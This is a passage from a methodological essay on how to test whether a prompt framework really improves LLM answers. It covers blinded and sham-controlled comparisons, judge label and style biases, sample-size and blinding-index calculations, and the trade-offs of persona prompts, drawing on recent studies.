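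Reversals partly cancel out, so a win rate over hundreds of tasks can be steady even when individual verdicts are not. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini reversed about one verdict in twenty, but none of the ten models it assessed switched between beating the reference model and losing to it. The bakery user has only one verdict, so there are no others to offset a reversal.

Generating the answers adds noise as well. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation between questions from the variation between a model's answers to the same question. If the model happened to write an unusually good framework answer, rerunning the judge would not remove that luck from the score. The pilot should therefore also include new answers to some of the tasks.

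### Build a sham framework

Medicine has long had to design fake treatments that resemble real ones. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) describes a sequence of steps for designing them, called DITTO. Researchers take the real treatment apart, identify its critical elements, remove the ones they want to test, consider the risks and practical problems, and improve the fake treatment.

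An author has to name the framework's active ingredient before building a sham, because the sham must leave that ingredient out. Suppose the bakery framework consists of the role of a pricing expert, a promise of rigorous reasoning, a demand for headings and seven steps of analysis. If the author credits the steps, the sham should keep the role, the promise, the headings and the two-page length, but replace the steps with seven others that sound sensible and contain no method, such as "consider the matter thoroughly". If the author credits the expert role, the sham has to drop the role and keep the steps.

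Like Orne's panic-button experiment, the sham condition keeps everything that suggests the result but removes the part that is supposed to produce it. If the sham answers beat the baseline as often as the framework answers do, the seven steps probably account for little of the framework's advantage.

However, a sham prompt can do harm. In their other experiment, Hu and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 charts of 61 letter Es that faced up, down, left or right. The full prompt contained a rule for working out the direction from the letter's shape. The control prompt kept the task description, the output format and a ban on certain kinds of reasoning, but not the rule. A minimal prompt had none of these extras.

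| Prompt | Letters classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Full prompt with the rule | 98.6% |
| Control prompt without the rule | 50.1% |
| Minimal prompt | 74.8% |

The full prompt gained 48.5 percentage points over the control but only 23.8 over the minimal prompt, because the control did worse than having almost no instructions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the control's extra structure suppressed a fallback strategy that the minimal prompt had left available. A framework author who compared only the framework and the sham would count the sham's harm as the framework's benefit, so the experiment also needs the plain baseline.

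Without the ban on reasoning, the rule came within 2.3 points of the full prompt on every chart, so the ban added nothing measurable. People who write long frameworks could use the same method to find out which pages they can delete.

Other shams have had less obvious faults. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tested whether small coding models learn from information about their errors. Its placebo kept the task and layout but replaced the useful information with empty text of the same shape. The pilot version accidentally damaged the task, and the researchers had to amend it. A framework would easily beat a sham that damages the task.

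In *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025), models played people at different ages. The sham intervention's prompt told simulated 18-year-olds that they had "a new cognitive toolkit for introspection", but asked them only to describe their reactions, with no need to look for solutions. Retaining the promise of a new tool was sensible, but telling people they don't need to look for solutions may itself lead to worse decisions, which could make the real intervention look better than it was.

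### Test the label and the request by themselves

To measure the effect of the label alone, the author can have the model write two baseline answers to each task in separate conversations. The author then tosses a coin to decide which one to label "framework-enhanced" and which "baseline" for the judge. Across many tasks, neither group of answers should be better, so a fair judge would give the falsely labelled answers a win rate of about 50%. Tapwal and colleagues used a similar design with paraphrased summaries.

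Using two exact copies of one answer would be simpler, but it would make the test too easy. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen models 102 pairs of identical, unlabeled answers. Both models called every pair a tie, under both neutral and strict instructions. A judge that notices two texts are identical may ignore any label on them, yet still follow the label when the texts differ.

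Usami and colleagues also checked whether these judges could recognise a better answer. The two models chose it in 82.4% and 87.3% of pairs with the neutral instructions, but in 58.8% and 79.4% with the strict instructions. A judge can therefore be perfect on identical pairs and still miss many real differences. A framework experiment should include some pairs with a known difference, such as a baseline answer and a copy with a serious error added. If the judge often misses the error, a blind win rate near 50% provides little evidence about the framework.

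The no-answer test adapts Orne's quasi-controls. The writer takes the complete request, deletes both answers, and asks a fresh model which answer the writer expects to win. The options are the first answer, the second answer and "impossible to tell". Given the original bakery request, a model should easily name the framework answer. Given a properly blind request, it should choose "impossible to tell" or name each answer about equally often.

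This test takes little work because the wording of the blind request hardly changes from task to task. If a model keeps naming the same side, the author can fix the wording before the main experiment. The answers may still contain clues even if the request passes the test. If it fails, the cue still may not have caused the verdict, as with Orne's sleeping capsules.

Another useful variation is to tell the judge the purpose of the experiment but not which answer is which. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) makes a similar comparison using classic psychology experiments, where some prompts tell a model that it is taking part in, say, a replication of a famous conformity study, while others present the same task as routine. A framework author could add "One of these answers was written with a framework" to half of the blind requests. If this changes the win rate, the judge is probably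 guessing which answer used the framework and adjusting its verdict.

### A worked example

Suppose an author compares the framework answers with the baselines under three conditions, with 200 tasks in each and no ties. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Framework win rate |
|---|---|
| Blind | 54% |
| True labels | 78% |
| Swapped labels | 32% |

An experiment with only true labels would show the framework winning almost four times out of five. The other two conditions show that most of this advantage comes from the label. The baseline wins 68% of the time when it is labeled "framework-enhanced".

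A simple model separates the two influences:

> logit P(win) = q + dL

The logit is the log odds of a win. Here q is the difference in quality as the judge sees it, and d is the strength of the label. L is 1 with true labels, −1 with swapped labels and 0 in the blind condition. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model of the same form, with terms for position and for a judge's preference for its own family of models.

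The two labelled conditions give two equations:

> q + d = logit(0.78) = 1.27
>
> q − d = logit(0.32) = −0.75

Half of their sum is q, about 0.26, and half of their difference is d, about 1.01. Without any label, a q of 0.26 corresponds to a win rate of 56%, close to the 54% in the blind condition. The label has a much larger effect than quality. If the answers were equally good, it would raise the win rate of the labelled one from 50% to 73%.

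Having the judge compare two baseline answers, one of which carries the false label, would test that figure. The labelled answer should also win about 73% of the time. If it wins only 55% of the time, the label's effect must depend on the answer it is attached to, and the simple model is wrong.

The 95% interval for the framework's blind win rate is about 47% to 61%. Because that range includes 50%, the experiment hasn't established a gain, but it hasn't shown that the framework is useless either.

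The blind condition should remain the main result, because only it estimates the difference in quality without assuming that the label is equally strong in both directions. Under that assumption, the labelled conditions also give an estimate of q. If each condition uses different tasks, the interval for q corresponds to a blind win rate of roughly 51% to 62%, which just excludes 50%. But "Framework-enhanced" may be more believable on an answer with seven headings than on a plain one. Suppose the answers are equally good, and the label adds 1.27 to the log odds of a framework answer but only 0.75 to those of a baseline. The labelled win rates would still be 78% and 32%.

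Katoch and colleagues point out that extra comparisons narrow the interval around a biased estimate without correcting the bias. With 10,000 tasks and true labels, the author would get 78%, plus or minus less than one point, but would still know very little about quality.

### How many tasks are enough

The author can calculate how many blind tasks it would take to tell a true win rate of 54% from 50%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that an experiment of this size would detect the difference four times out of five:

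> n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.54 × 0.46)]² ÷ (0.54 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,225

The number of tasks required depends heavily on the size of the gain. For a true win rate of 60%, about 194 tasks are enough. The author should choose the smallest gain worth having and calculate from that. The win rate in a small pilot is a poor basis for the calculation because it can easily be ten points too high or too low. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* similarly recommends using a small trial to find out whether the placebo works in practice, not to estimate the benefit of the treatment.

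An author with 200 tasks can't reach 1,225 by judging each pair seven times, because the 1,400 verdicts wouldn't be independent. If the framework suits the question about bakery prices, it will tend to win all seven times. Those verdicts show fairly well which response the judge tends to pick for that question, but they provide no evidence about questions the author didn't include.

A standard formula, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to the evaluation of language models, shows how much repetition is worth:

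> effective number of tasks = N × R ÷ [1 + (R − 1) × ρ]

N is the number of tasks, R the number of runs per task, and ρ the correlation between runs of the same task. Repeated runs count as new tasks when ρ is 0 and add nothing when ρ is 1.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured ρ for 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. On average, a model either succeeded on all five attempts or failed on all five for about 80% of the problems, and the median ρ was 0.744. At that ρ, 1,400 verdicts on 200 tasks provide about as much information as one verdict on each of 256 independent tasks. Unlimited runs on the same 200 tasks would raise that number only to 269.

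Ignoring the correlation gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for drawing conclusions about new problems. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow a correct interval by at most 23% compared with a single run. Their tests had right answers and didn't involve a judge, so ρ could be quite different in a framework experiment. If the judge chooses almost at random on each pair, ρ will be lower and repetition will help more. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating ρ with a pilot of two or three runs per problem.

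Repetition is more useful if the author cares only about a fixed list of tasks. A bakery that always asks the same ten questions can run each many times and get a precise answer for those ten.

Even careful researchers can make this mistake. Hu and colleagues' main experiment with the letter charts had 630 trials, but only six charts of Es, each used 30 times with each prompt. On four of the charts, all the letters faced the same way. Without the rule, the model tended to answer "right", which is correct for a chart of right-facing letters and wrong for most others. The control prompt's score of 50.1% therefore depends on which charts the researchers included, and the extremely small p-values can't account for that.

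*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) shows how misleading such intervals can be. In the study, three models scored the writing in four documents. Each document appeared under six file names, such as "Document_from_Claude", and each model scored every version 152 times in separate conversations. The next table shows how much higher or lower Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a document named after Claude than the same document named after a rival model, on a scale from 0 to 10.

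| Document | Difference |
|---|---|
| Part of a popular book | −0.56 |
| Overview of junior chess in Wales | −0.49 |
| Assignment for a teaching certificate | −0.09 |
| Sample exam answer | +0.75 |
| Average | −0.10 |

Popov's narrow interval for the average, −0.14 to −0.06, describes only these four documents. Treating them as a sample raises the standard error from 0.02 to about 0.30, so the average could easily be positive for other documents. Because four documents were too few, Popov ran another study with 90 texts based on 30 briefs, using the brief as the unit of analysis. Less than a fifth of the variation that labels caused in Claude's scores was consistent from text to text, compared with nearly two-thirds for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon.

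The label "framework-enhanced" might likewise help on some tasks and hurt on others. Two authors who each test it on a single, different question could reach opposite conclusions, even if each repeats the test many times.

Tasks can also be related, so 1,225 questions about the same bakery aren't equivalent to 1,225 questions about different businesses. When several questions share a business, the analysis should treat each business as a group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual methods for grouped data give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. Popov's second study collected 25,920 scores for less than $48, so most authors will run out of new, varied tasks before they run out of money for judging.

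### Check whether the blinding worked

Researchers running clinical trials often ask patients which treatment they think they received. A framework author can ask the judge a similar question after collecting the verdicts. In a new conversation, the author shows the judge a pair of answers, tells it that one was written using a framework, and asks it to identify that answer or reply that it can't tell.

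Heejung Bang's blinding index turns such guesses into a number:

> index = share of correct guesses − share of incorrect guesses

Replies of "can't tell" count towards the total but not as right or wrong. Random guessing would give an index of 0, while 1 means that every reply was correct and −1 that every reply was wrong. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives an example in which cardiologists guessed whether an initial reading came from an AI system or a human specialist. Of 1,740 replies about the AI readings, 557 were correct, 427 were incorrect and the rest were "don't know". The index is (557 − 427) ÷ 1,740, or 0.07. Researchers often accept values between −0.2 and 0.2, or between −0.3 and 0.3, as a rule of thumb.

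Each group in a trial has its own blinding index, and the two have to be read together. In one acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1, and 19 of the 21 who received the sham also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. Since almost everyone believed the same thing, belief can't explain much of the difference between the groups, even though the index of 1 alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single index instead. It subtracts the share of the control group who guessed "real" from the share of the treated group who did, which gives about 0.10 for this trial.

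The same pattern can occur when a judge sees one answer at a time. If it labels every well-organised answer as a framework answer, it will be right about nearly all the framework answers and wrong about most of the baselines, even though it can't tell them apart. Showing the answers in pairs avoids this because the judge has to choose between them.

A high index still doesn't prove that the blinding failed. A judge that knows one answer used a framework may assume that the framework helped, and guess that it produced whichever answer seems better. If the framework answer is better in 80% of pairs, the judge will guess correctly 80% of the time and incorrectly 20%, so the index will be 0.60 even if the judge recognised nothing about the framework and gave honest verdicts. The same problem arises in drug trials when patients conclude from their recovery that they must have had the real drug.

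The trial in *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* asked patients to explain their guess about which treatment they had received, which may help distinguish a patient who felt better from one who noticed something odd about the device. Asking for a reason is less useful with a model, because model judges' explanations often omit what influenced their judgments.

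A better test uses the pairs that the framework answer lost in the blind comparison. A judge that just names its preferred answer as the framework answer will be wrong about nearly all of these. If it still identifies the framework answer in most of them, it must be recognising something other than quality, perhaps the headings or the vocabulary. Pairs that human raters called equally good allow a similar check. But if the judge's guesses always match its verdicts, the author can't tell whether recognising the framework influenced the judge's preference or the judge just guessed that the answer it preferred came from the framework.

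Recognising which answer used the framework biases a verdict only if the judge also has some reason to favour the framework. The blind requests that mention a framework without identifying its answer can help test for this. If the framework's win rate is about the same with and without the mention, the judge probably isn't rewarding an answer for having used a framework, even if it can tell which one did.

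## What can a win in a blind comparison still hide?

Suppose the bakery framework wins 70% of its comparisons with a judge that hasn't been told about it. The user's hopes can't have influenced that judge, but the result still doesn't show that the pricing advice improved. The model had the framework in its context while it wrote, and may have produced answers that only look better. The judge may also favor the framework's style, regardless of the answers' content.

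### Answers written to look better

A framework described as "rigorous, expert-level reasoning" may lead the model to begin with "A rigorous analysis shows". The author can delete the framework's name from the answers, but not a confident tone throughout. Judges can respond to this kind of self-praise. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, the sentence that raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores was in the text the judge read and only praised the answer.

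The baseline can also be worse than usual if the request for it mentions the framework and so invites a plainer answer. The framework would then be compared with an artificially weak baseline. No study covered here tests this possibility, but generating the two answers in separate conversations rules it out.

Ahmed and colleagues measured style and accuracy separately in their experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, which gives a better idea of what happens during writing. In the arithmetic tasks, which had 50 runs per condition, exam-like prompts added an average of 363 characters of reasoning and 2 percentage points of accuracy at medium reasoning effort. At high effort, they added 296 characters and 12 points, or six more correct answers. Across tasks, growth in reasoning length correlated only weakly with improvement in accuracy (0.07 and 0.27).

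Some of the extra length came from the model following instructions. The exam-like prompts asked it to show its steps, while the others asked only for the answer, so the study can't separate the effect of an exam-like tone from the effect of explicitly asking for more text. Many frameworks also combine the two.

The code repair tasks show the difference between form and content more clearly. The model had to fix 19 short programs and return only the corrected code in a marked block. A script checked the format, then searched the code for patterns that a correct repair should contain. At high effort, the exam-like prompts raised the share of replies in the right format by 26 percentage points, or five programs, but the share with the expected patterns stayed the same. A judge who skimmed those replies would have seen tidier work and might have assumed the repairs were better.

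Praise in the prompt affected which mistakes the model made. Ahmed and colleagues told the model either that they valued caution or that they valued confident, concise answers. Accuracy was identical at medium effort, and at high effort the cautious version got three more answers right out of 24. But the confident version made eight confident mistakes, while the cautious version made four. A framework that tells a model to be decisive could therefore make bad advice more persuasive.

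### Separating the answer from its judgment

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) measured how the same extra text affects a writer and a judge. Four open models answered 1,500 questions, then answered them again after reading replies attributed to six named people. Judges scored the second answer twice, once on its own and once with the six replies in view. The replies worked much like a framework would, since the writer reads them and the judge may or may not see them.

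The replies changed the model's answers on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. A classifier estimated how likely each answer was to support a particular false claim. The average estimate was 14.2% when the model answered again without any replies, 32.6% after six wrong replies and 9.0% after six correct ones.

The replies also changed the scores most judges gave identical answers, but in different directions. Mistral 7B scored answers higher when all the visible replies were correct and lower when all were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B's scores hardly changed.

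A framework author can use the same design. Suppose a judge gives the baseline an average of 3.4 out of 5. It gives the framework answer 3.7 without seeing the framework, and 4.2 when it can read the framework too. These invented scores split the apparent gain into two parts:

> apparent gain = 4.2 − 3.4 = 0.8
>
> change in the answer = 3.7 − 3.4 = 0.3
>
> change in the judgment = 4.2 − 3.7 = 0.5

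Blinding removes the 0.5 but not the 0.3, which may combine real and cosmetic improvements. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, even the way a prompt presented information affected the blind scores. The writer's answers scored 0.07 to 0.15 points lower when the prompt attributed claims to named people than when it gave the same claims without names, although the judges never saw the names.

### Why more comparisons can't separate quality from style

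In the worked example with swapped labels, q stood for the difference in quality as the judge sees it. That quantity also includes any preference for the framework's style:

> logit P(framework answer wins) = difference in real quality + style bonus

A win rate of 70% corresponds to log odds of about 0.85. The next table shows three of the many ways to divide that total.

| Difference in real quality | Style bonus | Predicted win rate | Win rate if the judge ignored style |
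|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 50% |
| −0.40 | 1.25 | 70% | 40% |

The framework improves the answers in the first row, does nothing useful in the second, and makes them worse in the third. All three rows predict the same results, so another 10,000 comparisons would make the 70% figure more precise but wouldn't help determine which row is correct.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for comparisons among any number of answers. If x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, a standard model of the judge is:

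> logit P(A wins) = θ_A − θ_B + c × (x_A − x_B) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality, c is the style bonus and κ is the judge's preference for the first slot, which A occupies. If we add any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract the same amount from c, every predicted probability stays the same, so the comparisons can't show how much of an elaborate answer's advantage comes from quality and how much from style. We can estimate the slot preference separately, because the same pair can appear in both orders.

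The researchers confirmed the result on 48 sets of real verdicts from four open judges. Their measure of evidence is zero when every value of c fits the data equally well. It was zero for all 48 sets and stayed at zero with 26 times as many comparisons.

Statistical software will still produce a value for c by adding an assumption, usually that style and quality are unrelated. It then treats most of the apparent advantage of elaborate answers as bias. If every framework answer is elaborate and every baseline answer is plain, this assumption implies that the framework doesn't improve quality on average. The correction would then remove most of the framework's advantage even if the advantage were real.

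Xu and colleagues show that the same kind of correction can help on one dataset and harm on another. LLMBar includes pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. On one group of these pairs, correcting GPT-4o mini's judgments for length and formatting raised its agreement with the right answers from 58% to 86%, although the researchers used the right answers to fit the correction. On SummEval, a collection of summaries scored by people, longer summaries tended to be better. The method found 52% of the best summaries there before correction, but only 43% after a correction fitted without right answers.

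### Information that would separate them

One solution is to have the judge compare two versions of the same content, one plain and one elaborate. Their quality is the same by design, so the judge's choices reveal the style bonus. Xu and colleagues tried this with up to 40 pieces of content. Once the analysis accounted for which versions shared content, the evidence about the style bonus rose from zero to between 10.8 and 172.7, depending on the number of pieces.

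For the bakery framework, the author could rewrite each baseline in the framework's style without adding any advice. Suppose the judge chooses the restyled baseline over the original 65% of the time. That is a style bonus of 0.62 in log-odds, which leaves 0.23 of the original 0.85 for quality, or a win rate of about 56%. The calculation assumes that restyling adds nothing useful and that the bonus is the same for both kinds of answer. The first assumption may be wrong if headings help a busy baker find the right price, since part of the bonus would then reflect a real benefit.

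The other solution is to collect some verdicts that the author has good reason to trust, perhaps from experts. Xu and colleagues applied the correction only if the corrected ranking agreed with such verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one did. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule did not apply the correction to any of the 60 sets of answers where it would have done harm, though the true error rate could be as high as 6%. But even with 40 trusted comparisons, the rule applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where style was misleading the judge.

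### Cheap judges and frontier judges

How much this matters depends on the judge. Xu and colleagues built short answers from true and false statements, then added empty clauses to some of the answers to make them sound more authoritative. They asked 15 judges to compare the answers and checked whether the five best ranked highest. Five of the cheaper judges, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, found only 50% to 80% of the best answers. Correcting for elaboration raised this to between 76% and 100%.

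Seven stronger judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, found all five best answers without a correction. The paper concludes that the bias is strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones, but it tested the frontier judges too little to support the claim about them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged only one set of answers, and none of the seven judged more than three.

The estimated bonuses for elaborate answers ranged from 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.63 for DeepSeek-V4-flash, with 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A bonus of 0.46 would give an elaborate answer a 61% win rate against an equally good plain one. That bonus wasn't enough to hide a clear difference in the number of correct statements, but a framework's gain might be smaller than that difference.

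The experiment may also help explain why earlier studies disagree about length. GPT-4o mini chose the elaborate version in every pair with equal content, and chose a version with extra formatting just as consistently. But it marked answers down for obvious filler, as the 2026 judges did in the study by Lukassen and colleagues. Judges may give lower scores for recognisable padding but higher scores for padding that resembles substance, which a good framework is more likely to produce.

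### What a ranking model can correct

Katoch and colleagues corrected for several biases at once. Their model for comparing chatbots has this form:

> logit P(A beats B) = ability of A − ability of B + position term + judge's affinity for A − judge's affinity for B + β × difference in length

In the fit to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, an answer one standard deviation longer gained 0.163 in log odds, which would give it a 54% win rate against an equally good answer. An answer from GPT-4's own model family gained 0.411, which would give it a win rate of about 60%, but the paper gives no margin of error for this.

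The position term was −0.165, a bias toward the second answer. The paper treats this bias as confirmed, but the printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The upper bound is probably missing a minus sign, since an interval ending at −0.076 would be centred on the estimate.

The model can correct for position if the order of the answers varies, but affinity is harder to correct for. If GPT-4 is the only judge and prefers GPT models, it may be biased or those models may be better, and we can't tell which from its verdicts alone. Judges from several model families would help, provided each favours only its own family. In a framework test, the affinity problem mostly disappears because one model wrote both answers, though the differences in familiarity already described remain.

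If framework answers are sometimes longer than the baselines and sometimes shorter, the author can correct for length by estimating how the win rate changes with it and predicting the rate for answers of equal length. If framework answers are always twice as long, the data contain no pairs of similar length, and the prediction is mostly guesswork. Even with good variation, the correction assumes that length itself adds no value. An answer about a bakery may be longer because it includes the cost of rent, and penalising the extra lines would remove a real improvement.

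Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated such corrected scores at scale. They also assume that each chatbot has a single level of ability, which is a particular problem for frameworks because a framework can make an answer better in one respect and worse in another.

### Role prompts win on depth and lose elsewhere

Recent tests of role prompts, or personas, such as "answer as a cardiologist" show this trade-off. These prompts are often part of a framework, and some authors use little else. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests that assigned a role and made a second version of each without it. They added the same checkable instructions to both versions, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas.

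A judge compared the answers on one quality at a time, in both orders, using criteria that never mentioned a role. A program separately checked whether the answers followed the added instructions, which the judge ignored. For the six models with pairwise results, the table shows how often the role answer won on two qualities and how often each version followed every instruction.

| Model | Role wins on expert depth | Role wins on avoiding unsupported details | Followed every instruction, no role | Followed every instruction, with role |
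|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 69.7% | 33.6% | 76.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68.5% | 31.3% | 80.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 71.0% | 30.1% | 80.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 71.3% | 28.3% | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 35.7% | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.8% | 22.4% | 89.0% | 58.9% |

The role answers also won between 60.0% (Llama) and 66.5% of comparisons on whether the result was complete and usable. The gain in depth is unlikely to be a quirk of one judge or a reward for length, because it held when Ji and colleagues compared answers of similar length and when judges from three other developers scored a sample. Three people who scored 100 pairs without knowing which answer had the role agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with one another. But they used the same checklists as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applied the criteria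 properly, not that the criteria cover everything a user wants.

An author who saw only the verdicts on depth would have missed the broken instructions. Instruction following fell by 17 to 30 percentage points across all eight models in the study when they were given a role, and controlling for length barely changed the decline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed fewer instructions with a role and gained no depth.

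The unsupported details were mostly statistics and names of people or institutions. The average score fell only slightly, and the drop disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. Longer answers gave the models more room to add specifics that nothing in the conversation supported. These specifics can make an answer sound expert, so a judge who can't check them may reward them.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found a different drawback, a loss of clarity. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers blind. With the best method of choosing a role, expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy barely changed. The average over six qualities was 4.38 with the role and 4.39 without it. Whether a blind comparison favoured the role would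 therefore depend on whether the judge was asked to pick the more expert answer or the clearer one.

The role did slightly better on requests for advice, but worse on requests for an explanation and on finance questions. The bakery question asks for advice about money, so these averages don't predict which answer would win.

### Outcomes that need no opinion

The judge's taste doesn't affect the score when a program compares each answer with a key or runs the model's code against a set of tests. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) used both a judge and a key. Detailed expert roles raised the judge's scores in five of eight categories of open-ended questions. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. This shows that a higher score from a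 judge can't replace a test of accuracy, but it doesn't prove that roles fooled the judge, because the two tests used different questions.

Some techniques pass such a test. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) applied eight prompting techniques, one of them a plain request for the answer, to ten sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows how many percentage points each of the other seven changed accuracy by. Eight models received no instruction to reason except any in the prompt, and four reasoned by default.

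| Technique | Models not set to reason | Models that already reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write similar practice questions first | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Make a plan, then follow it | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Think step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Think step by step as a reliability engineer | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Use step-by-step inductive reasoning | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Repeat the question | −1.15 | −0.39 |
| Write a background document first | −1.09 | −2.95 |

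The first five techniques clearly helped the models that weren't set to reason, but the differences among the five could easily be due to chance. This comparison works rather like a test against a sham framework. "Think step by step" did as well as more elaborate instructions, so the elaborate parts added no measurable benefit. Assigning the model the role of reliability engineer didn't help either, though few of the questions were about engineering.

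None of the techniques improved the models that already reasoned. Turning reasoning on helped some models more, adding 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. A framework known for improving older models may therefore do little for a current one.

Solved examples can also help. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 200 questions from each of six datasets. Average accuracy was 74.5% with instructions alone, 77.8% with 200 fixed examples and 78.3% with the five most similar examples from a pool of 300. On elementary mathematics, similar examples raised accuracy from 54.5% to 66.0%. On BoolQ, a reading test, instructions alone did best, at 90.0%. Having a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions did not raise average accuracy.

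Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best setups on any dataset they tested this way. The runner-up usually had examples too, so this result doesn't show that examples were useless. They didn't test the difference between setups with examples and setups with only instructions.

Tone seems to matter much less. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times in each of several tones. It averaged 88.6% with flattering prompts, 88.5% with very polite ones and 88.7% with polite ones. Repeated runs in a single tone differed by more than a percentage point. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports changes of about 2% at most from adding encouragement, joy, anger or insecurity to a prompt. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found only small average shifts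 from fixed emotional openings, but more reliable gains from choosing an emotion to suit each question.

Even on a test with an answer key, the score depends on how the scoring program finds the answer in each reply. Under a technique that has the model write practice questions first, the reply also contains the answers to those questions, in the same format as the final answer. When Preet and colleagues had the program read the first answer instead of the last, that technique's accuracy changed by more than 30 points, while the accuracy of the other techniques hardly changed. An author should read a sample of the replies to check that the program is scoring the final answer.

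### When the task has no answer key

Pricing advice has no single right answer, but parts of it can still be checked. A program can test whether the recommended price covers the costs in the question, whether the arithmetic is correct and whether the answer respects a stated limit. A person can look up any statistics the answer cites. Ji and colleagues added checkable instructions to open-ended tasks for this reason, and those instructions revealed the largest drawback of the role prompts.

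An author can also plant a problem in the question, such as leaving rent out of the bakery's list of costs, and count how many answers mention the omission. Some questions should have no such problem, because a framework that tells the model to look for omissions may lead it to report false ones. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) take a similar precaution in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*. When they test prompts that emphasise contradictions, they measure both how many real contradictions a model finds and how often it reports a contradiction.

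When only a judge can assess the answers, it helps to give the judge reliable information. Guerra and colleagues had judges score answers already known to be right or wrong. Without the answer key, the judges gave 73.3% of the correct answers a 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 97.5% when they could see the key. The average gap in score between correct and incorrect answers grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points. For the bakery, an accountant who hasn't seen any of the answers could write a short list of points that good advice should cover. The accountant shouldn't take these points from the framework, and the judge would use the same list for both answers.

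The author should also ask the judge to score depth, clarity and accuracy separately, and should decide beforehand how much each counts. In Xiao and colleagues' results, a small change in those weights would change the winner.
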